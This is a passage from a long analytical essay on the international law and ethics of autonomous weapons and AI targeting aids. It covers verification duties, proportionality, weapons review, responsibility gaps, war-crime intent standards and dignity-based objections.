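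This comparison can also favour the autonomous weapon. If the enemy is jamming every radio link, the realistic alternative to using it may be to shell the whole field. The United States argues that a system that attacks only enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than artillery or a minefield, and that the law might even require its use as a precaution. The argument depends on evidence that the system discriminates better in that kind of place, and on the army having a good reason to attack the area.

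### The farmer and the analyst

Now suppose the same false match appears on an analyst's screen, she accepts it, and a pilot attacks the farmer based on her information. The legality of the attack depends on whether the people who decided on it did everything feasible to verify the target, and whether they were entitled to rely on the software. The weapon's predictability is hardly in doubt, because it hit what its users meant to hit.

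The United States offers a fairly practical test for this. Relying on an automated assessment must be consistent with due regard for civilians, which depends on several considerations, including

1. how accurately and consistently the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones,
2. whether the operator gives its output appropriate weight compared with other information, and
3. how urgent the decision is.

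Relying on the software may be reasonable if soldiers are under rocket fire from the direction of the field, intelligence had placed a launcher team there, and the software rarely makes this mistake. The attack could then be lawful even though it killed an innocent man. If nobody were in danger and the footage showed an irrigation ditch, the analyst would have to look further before anyone attacked.

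The first consideration needs care because the American paper expresses it as a rate of "false positives". For the imagined army that screened 10,000 people, more than half of the nominations were wrong even at a false positive rate of 1%, so a lawyer who hears only that rate could easily approve relying on the system far too much.

Urgency is also easy to misuse. When a target appears suddenly, Quéguiner accepts that attackers may have to speed up the analysis with criteria they set beforehand, but says they must still leave room for practical precautions. Citing Human Rights Watch, he reports that in Iraq in 2003, estimating civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned attacks and much less well for sudden ones. A long queue of nominations does not create this kind of urgency. If none of the people on the list is about to attack anyone, the army can check and attack fewer of them.

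Quéguiner's reading implies that a match does not end the duty to verify while other feasible checks remain. If a drone could safely have watched the farmer for five more minutes, an analyst who looked at one still image did not do everything feasible. The 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described would be hard to defend for the same reason, unless there was no time for more.

Dorsey and Bo's legal criticism of decision support focuses on precautions. They argue that speed, system error and cognitive bias can distort human oversight, and they urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. Article 57 can address much of this criticism, since an attacker who lets software replace feasible checks violates the article whether or not a person launched the attack. But a commander has plenty of room to argue afterwards that checks weren't "feasible" because there was no time.

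Software can influence a legal classification without producing one. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy describes a system that flags possible threats from how people walk or behave. It may flag a disabled civilian because its training data did not include her gait. The system has not classified her as a fighter, but an officer who already associates such movement with a threat may do so, and is unlikely to notice the error. Greipl thinks that requiring users to spend time on each output might help but would probably not be enough.

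### Judging proportionality in advance

Even if the man in the field really is a fighter, an attack on him must be proportionate. Lawyers disagree about how far in advance the expected civilian harm can be compared with the military advantage, and some question whether a person has to make the comparison.

There is a good case for judging proportionality close to the moment of attack, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change. An empty street may fill up when school lets out, and destroying a bridge may bring no advantage once the enemy has crossed it. The ICRC holds that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

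The ICRC nevertheless accepts that users of an autonomous weapon have to make their legal assessment at activation, since they have no later opportunity. It treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The United States takes a looser view, in which merely activating a weapon might not be an "attack". Both allow an advance judgement, but the ICRC wants it to cover every possible strike, whereas under the American paper the commander assesses whether activating the weapon would pose an excessive risk to civilians.

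An invented example shows how much this can matter. A munition will attack the first enemy radar it finds, and it is equally likely to find any of ten first. Nine stand in open country, where a strike would harm no civilians. The tenth stands beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill 20 residents. On average, a launch would kill two civilians. Suppose a reasonable commander would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a radar, but not 20. If he may weigh the overall risk, the launch is proportionate. If every possible strike has to be acceptable, the launch is disproportionate unless he keeps the munition away from the flats.

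The gap is narrower in practice, because the United States also expects commanders to take further feasible precautions even when the risk is not excessive. A commander who can exclude the flats from the search area should do so under either approach. The approaches differ when he cannot, for instance because he does not know which radar stands near people's homes. The ICRC's approach seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since the nine harmless possible outcomes do not protect the residents of the flats. It would also rule out many uses of autonomous weapons in cities, as the ICRC intends.

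A related dispute concerns how to assess the military advantage. Several states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, say that attackers must assess it for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those by a set of munitions that destroy the radars of one air-defence system. But the operation must be a finite event with defined limits, so an army cannot send out munitions for a month and justify each strike by its contribution to winning the war.

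Jensen goes further than either. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. The legal standard should then be the best possible application of the law, whether by a person or a machine. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system" but thought human control could be a useful way to follow the law. States disagree. Germany and Greece hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, while Britain looks for human control across a weapon's whole life, from development to use.

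Critics of Jensen's position can point to the words "those who plan or decide", which Greipl calls one of the few evident signs in the treaties that the law presupposes a human decision-maker. Jensen replies that the phrase includes the people who order an autonomous weapon into battle, so the duty always applies to someone. This addresses the worry that nobody would be accountable, but it leaves those people responsible for a comparison they did not make and may be unable to check.

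The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, raises a practical objection. Terms such as "excessive" may be vague on purpose, so that people can take account of context and others can later contest their decisions, but a learning system needs precise labels. Engineers can test whether software distinguishes tanks from buses by showing it tanks and buses. To test its judgement of proportionality in the same way, they would need a large set of attacks that everyone agreed were lawful or unlawful, and no such set exists. This makes it very hard to show that a machine judges proportionality better than a person does, though it doesn't prove that the law forbids a machine to make the judgement.

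With decision support, a person remains in charge of weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, but may stop doing it. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, warns that over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgement that a lawful decision needs. Suppose a screen shows a forecast of four civilian deaths in green, because someone earlier set a limit of five for that class of target. An officer who approves the attack because the number is green has not considered what this attack would achieve. If the target is a cook whose unit is about to surrender, the attack would achieve so little that four deaths are plainly too many.

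The casualty limits that Israeli officers described in Gaza were likewise judgements made in advance, even though people approved each attack. A limit can still be useful if attacks expected to exceed it are referred to a more senior officer, but it becomes dangerous when staff treat every attack below it as lawful.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the same protocol applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Roughly, "means" covers equipment and "method" covers how forces use it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it also reviews its new weapons.

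Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review. The reviewer has to establish that users can direct the weapon at specific military objectives and limit its effects where they expect to use it. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if nobody can understand, predict or explain what it will attack, and compares using one to firing blind. It is especially doubtful about weapons that keep learning after activation, and about complex swarms whose behaviour people can predict only as probabilities.

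The objection to probabilities seems too strong if taken literally, since gunners can also only estimate the probability that a shell will land in a given place. But they have fired thousands of similar shells and know roughly how far one can stray. A reviewer who has seen a swarm fly 20 times over a desert has no comparable basis for predicting what it will do over a town.

The outcome of a review depends on the weapon's intended use. A missile that recognises the radar its operator has picked may pass easily, but a commander who sends it to search an area for any radar is using it in a way the reviewer never assessed. The United States warns that such unplanned uses may create unanticipated problems. States must also repeat the review when a modification changes what a weapon does. The ICRC considers this to include changes that machine learning makes to how the weapon selects targets.

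It is less clear whether software that only recommends needs a review. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that it does if it is part of a weapon platform, which makes it a means of warfare, or if it influences how forces use weapons, which makes it a method of warfare. They add that states and experts have yet to address the issue systematically.

The ICRC's second category is broad enough to include weather forecasts, which influence how an air force uses its bombs but which nobody submits for weapons review. Excluding everything that isn't attached to a weapon would be worse, because a program that nominates people for attack may have more influence over who dies than the choice of bomb. A sensible rule would cover systems whose output helps determine whom or what forces attack, or how much civilian harm they expect. This would include Lavender and Maven but not software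 that schedules truck repairs.

Unlike a munition, a program that nominates targets strikes nothing itself, so a reviewer would have to examine the procedure around it, including what share of its nominations have been wrong in similar conditions and what its users must check for themselves. A lawyer might approve it on condition that nobody attacks based on a nomination alone. Lowering the score required to put someone on the list would then call for a new review, even if the code stayed the same, because it changes who becomes a target. Connecting the program to a weapon that fires on its output would also require a new review.

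The quality of a legal review is limited by the quality of the testing it relies on. Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test and verify it, and so are testing it on the battlefield. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the results. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a lawyer examined a targeting program.

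### Force outside armed conflict

Human rights law sets a much stricter test when police, border guards or soldiers use force outside an armed conflict. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing. Under the United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, law enforcement officials may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. The covenant still applies in wartime, but the law of armed conflict largely determines which killings in battle are arbitrary.

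In a war, soldiers may generally attack an enemy fighter because he is a fighter, even while he is asleep. In police work, however, correctly identifying a murderer does not allow officers to shoot him in his sleep, because the legality of lethal force depends on what he is about to do and whether anything less would stop him.

The analysis of the armed drone at the ammunition depot would be different in peacetime. An attack on the mechanic would be unlawful, and an attack on a real saboteur would usually be unlawful too if he was cutting the fence and a guard could still arrest him. More accurate software would not solve this, because the people who activate the drone would have to know in advance that killing whoever matches the profile will be the only way to save a life. It is hard to think of a target profile for people that could guarantee this. A system that lowers a barrier in front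 of a speeding lorry is easier to justify, provided it is unlikely to kill the driver.

In a 2018 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right and other international law. The committee has not called these weapons unlawful in every case.

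A case from long before AI is a useful precedent for systems that recommend. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. The soldiers had been told in a briefing that the suspects had planted a car bomb and could set it off by remote control. None of the three was armed or carried a detonator, and the car they had parked there contained no bomb.

In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, with good reason, what they had been told, and it did not find that their actions in themselves violated the right to life. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated that right in how it controlled the operation, partly because the authorities had not sufficiently allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

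The same reasoning could apply when an armed officer receives a face recognition alert that reads "terrorist, carrying explosives". If the alert was based on a 70% match with a photograph and an analyst's guess about a rucksack, the officer who shoots may have acted on an honest and reasonable belief. The state could still be responsible for the death because it presented an uncertain assessment as fact.

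## Who is responsible for a wrongful strike?

In the Gibraltar case, the court found the state at fault for three deaths but did not blame the soldiers who fired. People usually also want to know which person is to blame for a wrongful killing. Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. They call this a responsibility gap.

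### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Matthias about learning machines in general, introduced the term. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer transfers control of a machine to its user through a manual that explains what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its manufacturer is responsible.

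A machine that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do so. The programmer wrote a sound program, but the rover's route depended on what it had recorded on Mars, so neither of them could have predicted it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so deliberately, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has five steps:

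1. An army may use a weapon only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a weapon that learns may do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. It would be unfair to blame the commander, who sent the weapon into battle but did not choose its target.
4. It would be pointless to blame the machine, because blame implies punishment and a machine cannot suffer.
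5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

The first step rests mainly on respect for the enemy, so it resembles the objection that killing by machine violates human dignity. Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

The third step is the most disputed. A commander who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will go astray, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to existing autonomous weapons but would fail for a weapon that really chose its own targets, for reasons of its own. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions and are not fully under their commanders' control, but cannot bear full blame for what they do.

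On its own terms, Sparrow's argument does not cover the munition that mistakes a farmer's pipe for a rocket launcher, as long as its software and target profile stay fixed after launch. Its commander is in much the same position as the artillery officer. Part of Matthias's problem remains, because nobody can tell by inspecting a trained image classifier which objects it will confuse. But people can test it on pipes, and if they didn't, their ignorance does little to excuse them.

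### Who could take the blame

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the third step even for much more autonomous weapons. They argue that anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone unfit for it is responsible for the result. It is negligent, for example, to hand a learner the car keys and stay at home. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for what those children did.

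They do accept a narrower gap, which they explain with the example of a bridge. If the bridge is marked for five tons and collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible. But if it is destroyed by a flood expected only once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, a malaria drug might meet its required standard even though one patient in 1,000 hallucinates. Its maker is responsible for the hallucinations, since it knowingly sells a drug that can cause them, but nobody is blameworthy.

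Suppose a regulator accepted one wrongly attacked civilian per 1,000 engagements. That civilian's family could then learn that everyone involved had met the standard. They could not check this from the one strike, because measuring such a rate takes many engagements. The comparison with a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations is also imperfect, because the patient who hallucinates at least gets protection from malaria, while the civilian gains nothing from the weapon. Simpson and Müller therefore think the main question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and they give public authorities the duty to regulate it. If the standard is too lenient, some of the responsibility falls on the public authorities that set it.

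Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a president or general agrees in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do. A ship's captain already answers for the crew in a similar way. Champagne and Tonkens consider this fair because it is voluntary, and say the army should not use the weapons if nobody is willing to sign. They do not endorse the weapons.

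The proposal would give a senior person a strong reason to insist on testing. But a criminal court could hardly convict a general of murder merely because he had agreed to take the blame. The promise would also have little effect if his own government did not want to punish him.

States can also compensate victims without blaming any individual. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A state could pay the farmer's family on the same basis. This would help them, but it wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the decision.

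### The person who approved

With decision support, a particular person approves the strike, so there seems to be no gap in responsibility. Sparrow agreed that human approval would avoid his problem for a while, but he expected a version of it to return once people relied heavily on a machine's analysis. He described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marking each aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether the pilot is responsible if an icon is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had relied on a symbol of this kind.

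Matthias's paper helps explain why an approver may be unable to judge. People cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or that works too fast for them. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis, but the software is needed only because no expert is available. Armies that buy targeting software because they are short of analysts face the same difficulty.

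The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, published an officer's account of how such an approval might go. At 2:47 in the morning, a commander receives a recommendation from an allied country's AI with a confidence score of 0.94. Intelligence staff the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the file. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer's advice, and has to consider whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about it for six months. If it had killed a family, investigators would have known immediately who approved it and when, but they would have needed much longer to find out who trained the model and on what data.

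*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports still focused on the pilots. By the standards of its certification, the autopilot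 had worked correctly because it had handed control back as designed, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

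Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She does not claim that operators are always innocent, and the Air France pilots had enough time and information to recover. Operators do not always get the blame, either: when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Investigators had already spent months looking for the cause by the time the accidents became public.

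After an air strike, people are more likely to blame the operator because of the order in which information comes out. The public may hear of the deaths within hours, while the software's settings stay secret. In the Minab case, officials mentioned overreliance on AI only months after the first reports of human error.

### Tracking and tracing

It would help to have a better test of whether people controlled a strike than whether someone pressed a button. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt one from the philosophy of free will. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a single mind to a system of people, machines and procedures. They derive two conditions for meaningful human control, the requirement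 that people understand and influence a use of force enough to be answerable for it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Applying it means asking what would have happened if the facts had been different, for example whether the attack would have stopped if there had been children at the target. A system can give correct answers and still fail the condition. Researchers found that software for telling wolves from huskies was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

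Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This person need not be present when the strike happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink beforehand.

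The person who understands a weapon's limits and the person who accepts responsibility for its use can easily be different people. The programmers may know the limits but consider the weapon's use the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well, because nobody both understands the limits and accepts responsibility.

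Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Wood (2026), who defends some weapons that nobody can recall after launch, gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farms and building sites, or launch it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The table applies the two conditions to this weapon and to an approver with 20 seconds.

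| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An approver has 20 seconds and checks only that the person on the list is a man | Fails, because a male civilian would get the same approval | Fails for the approver, who does not know why the software chose him, but may lead to a senior officer who does |
| An approver has 20 seconds for a last look after watching a rocket launcher for six hours | Passes, because she would refuse if a child walked into the picture | Passes, if she knows what the sensors can miss and that she will answer for the strike |
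| A commander launches the anti-tank weapon for one hour at night, far from farms and building sites | Passes, if the limits keep it away from everything it could mistake for a tank | Passes, because the commander chose the limits with the weapon's weaknesses in mind |
| A commander launches the same weapon over farmland at harvest time, believing that it recognises tractors | Fails, because it would attack a tractor | Fails, unless someone else who knew its limits accepted responsibility for this use |

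In the first case, a failure by the approver does not necessarily leave a gap in responsibility. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, whoever adopted its lists knowing their error rate was 10% understood the risk much better than an officer with 20 seconds per name. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be under meaningful human control even when it serves bad aims. If senior officers knowingly chose speed over accuracy and the system provided that speed, they were in control and are to blame.

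Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are less optimistic about autonomous weapons than the third case may suggest. In 2018 they doubted that commanders understood such weapons well enough, and thought that a weapon attacking without supervision in an unstructured environment would fail the tracking condition. Wood considers that condition too strict, because the owner of a thermostat controls it even though it cannot detect that a visitor has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous. If the visitor falls ill, the owner has been careless. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can keep control by simplifying the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A commander who chooses an empty area at night does something similar.

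### What a war crime requires

Criminal courts ask a narrower question than philosophers do. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally allows a war crime conviction only if the accused acted with both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this standard excludes recklessness, even when someone foresees a harmful outcome and accepts the risk. The court confirmed this strict reading in its case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

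An analyst who honestly mistakes the farmer for a fighter does not intend to attack a civilian, and neither does the commander whose munition misidentifies him. Most wrongful strikes of either kind would therefore not be war crimes at this court, but the same is true of mistakes made without AI. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but did not treat the attack as a war crime, because it found that the crew had not known the building was a hospital.

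Responsibility is harder to assign when an officer approves a long list of targets. Suppose he approves 50 people, knowing that each has a one-in-ten chance of being a civilian. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is a civilian is above 99%, and about five probably are. A prosecutor could argue that the officer knew civilians would die. The defence would reply that he intended to hit a fighter each time. The statute does not specify whether a court may consider the approvals together.

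Some other rules cover more conduct. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" if this causes death or serious injury. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that word to include recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article in which Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, concludes that even a standard of accepted risk would miss most cases in which people and machines work together, because the machine changes the conditions in which people think. A person has to be aware of a risk to accept it, and an analyst who has come to trust the software may not be. The automation bias that led her to approve the strike could therefore also protect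 her from conviction.

Responsibility also depends on whether the operator has to approve an attack or can only veto it, because approving is an act and failing to veto is an omission. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes conduct, such as directing an attack against civilians, while the protocol punishes causing a result, such as death. Legal systems that let an omission count as committing a crime generally do so only for crimes of result. Suppose a weapon set to attack tanks turns towards a bus full of civilians, and an operator who sees this deliberately doesn't press the abort button. He may be as morally guilty as someone who approved the attack, but it could be harder to convict him under the Rome Statute.

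Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that mistakes in targeting need not always leave gaps in accountability. States could narrow these gaps by making reckless attacks a crime in their own law, whether a person or a machine made the final selection of the target.

### Commanders and states

Under command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The Rome Statute requires that the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. A commander who ignores reports that analysts are knowingly approving civilians as targets could be convicted on this basis.

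Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime. A munition cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who makes an honest mistake has not committed one, so in both cases the commander may not be liable under this doctrine. Some lawyers would treat the weapon as a subordinate, but Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, rejects this as impracticable. A commander who deliberately sends a weapon to kill civilians is still guilty of the attack himself.

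Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even when soldiers exceed their orders. This applies whether a soldier approved a system's recommendation or launched a weapon that selected its own target. Nobody has to prove that a particular person was reckless, or even identify the person.

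These rules still require a breach. If the army did everything feasible to verify the target and the attack was otherwise lawful, its state owes the farmer's family nothing under them, even if he was innocent. Families also usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim, because foreign courts often cannot hear it. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 for shooting down Flight 655. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

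## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

Even if someone answered for every wrongful strike and every bereaved family received compensation, many people would still object to letting a machine choose whom to kill, often because they expect it to choose badly. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, but he would not let it make the decision, because he believes close combat takes a kind of judgement that computers lack.

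That objection depends on a claim about what computers can do, and would fail if the claim were false. Suppose engineers build an autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers about whom the law allows them to attack. Some opponents would still say that killing a person violates his dignity when nobody has considered his life. Others would say that a machine programmed to follow the law cannot spare someone the law allows it to kill.

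### Killing without considering a life

The philosopher Peter Asaro co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called in 2009 for talks on banning autonomous weapons. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that any use of force that takes human lives requires an informed and considered human decision about those lives. He compares targeting with a trial. He would reject replacing a jury with a computer even if the computer reached verdicts more reliably, because he thinks defendants have a right to appeal to human understanding. In his view, the law of war likewise requires soldiers to deliberate about the lives an attack may take, even if a machine has already arrived at the right answer.

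The comparison fits some targets better than others. Enemies may attack a soldier in a trench simply for being a soldier, so he is not on trial for his conduct. But a man whom software has marked as a secret member of an armed group has in effect received a verdict on his conduct without hearing the charge.

Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object, because the target has no way, "futile or not", to appeal to the enemy's humanity. He interpreted the right to life as a right to a life with dignity. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which he was a member, adopted that interpretation in its comment on the right to life.

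Arguments based on dignity are hard to assess because people disagree about what it means, and Amanda Sharkey (2018) reviews several competing accounts. Two versions of the argument have quite different consequences for autonomous weapons. In one, the wrong is that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so it is enough for a person to make the final decision, however thoughtlessly. In the other, the wrong is that nobody reflected on the killing, which a thoughtless person can also be guilty of.

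Neither version has much force when the target is an object. A Phalanx that shoots down a missile, for example, does not deprive anyone of consideration. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack objects but restrict it for lethal weapons.

### The freedom not to fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law at least as well as people do. They point out that the law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never requires them to, so a soldier may hold fire for any reason.

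They take an example from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man struck him as a fellow creature, and he did not fire. He also admitted that he was a poor shot. An autonomous weapon set to attack enemy soldiers would have attacked the man, and the attack would have been lawful.

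Many people explain the value of such moments by compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky see merit in that, but critics can reply that soldiers who can feel pity can also feel rage. They therefore base their argument on the soldier's ability to choose, whatever the motive. As long as a person controls the weapon, its target can hope to be spared. Once the machine acts alone, its programming determines the outcome. They also warn that machines could use force wherever the law allows it. If soldiers spare one lawful target in 20 and the machines that replace them spare none, more people will die, even if every killing is lawful.

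They concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that engineers might program restraint into a weapon, though they see few signs that any state plans to. A rule against attacking half-dressed people would have saved the man in Spain, but it would not help a soldier who is bathing or smoking a cigarette unless someone had thought of those cases too.

The appeal to choice itself has a weakness. If all that matters is that the outcome stays open, it would be enough to add a random number generator that makes the weapon hold fire once in a hundred attacks. Hardly anyone would think this restores the target's dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that even a soldier's whim is his own choice, while a random number is nobody's. But Orwell's story is persuasive because something he saw gave him a reason to hold fire.

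### Fear, anger and mercy

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than soldiers. As Asaro reports, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack prohibited by the law, the rules of engagement or the commander's orders. A robot does not need to protect itself. At a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, because he could die if he waits three more seconds. A robot could wait, and if the driver turned out to be a bomber, the army would lose a machine. A robot also would not take revenge on a village for the death of a friend.

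Asaro doubts that programmers could turn the law into such software. To decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for instance, soldiers have to interpret his intentions and the likely effects of his actions. But if the software did work, Arkin's argument would be strong, because soldiers do commit atrocities. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers, which robots with a working governor would not have done.

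Yet some soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to rescue them. Robots' behavior would have depended on who controlled the governor. If an officer who wanted the massacre could switch it off, or label the villagers as fighters, no robot would have refused. The ability to refuse therefore protects civilians from unlawful orders, as well as protecting enemy soldiers from lawful attacks.

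The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, argues that anyone who credits soldiers with compassion must also count the times they intentionally killed civilians. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, soldiers spare 30 enemy fighters out of mercy and kill 20 civilians out of fear or anger. Machines that always complied with the law would kill the 30 fighters and spare the 20 civilians. Ten more people would die, but many would accept this because the law protects civilians much more strongly than fighters.

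Nobody knows the real numbers. If machines outperformed soldiers by a wide enough margin, Shany and Shereshevsky could accept the weapons, but Asaro could not, because his principle allows no exception for good performance. His position is hard to defend in this example, since the soldiers who killed the 20 civilians in panic or rage did not deliberate either.

Arkin's argument supports keeping soldiers out of danger more clearly than it supports letting machines decide. The operator of a remote-controlled robot at the checkpoint could also wait without being in danger. Asaro quotes Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, as saying in 2011 that people who operate weapons from a safe distance often have time to choose their targets carefully.

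Engineers could also use the governor to check human decisions, so that an attack would go ahead only if a person ordered it and the software found no legal obstacle. This would protect villagers from angry soldiers and leave someone like Orwell free not to fire. It would also improve human decisions, which is what Asaro wants research money to support. The arrangement fails when the enemy jams the radio link or attacks faster than anyone can respond, so the case for letting machines decide is strongest in those situations.

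### Weapons that consider nobody

Armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench may never see the men in it, and cannot stop a shell in flight if they raise a white flag. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, opens his reply to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report against "killer robots" with Seneca's remark that a sword is only a tool in the killer's hands. On this view, an autonomous weapon is also a tool, and the commander who launches it does the killing.

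Opponents can answer that the gunner decides to attack the people in this trench now, whereas a commander who sends a munition to search four square kilometres decides only to attack whatever matches the profile. The difference is real, but it is one of degree. Firing a shell at night into a grid square may involve less thought about the victims than sending a munition that can attack only what matches a narrow profile.

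Landmines involve even less. The campaign group Article 36, in a statement that the ICRC reproduces, argues that mines and fully autonomous robots share an essential feature, which is that both respond with force to a signal, whether the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. People who make the dignity argument can consistently condemn mines too.

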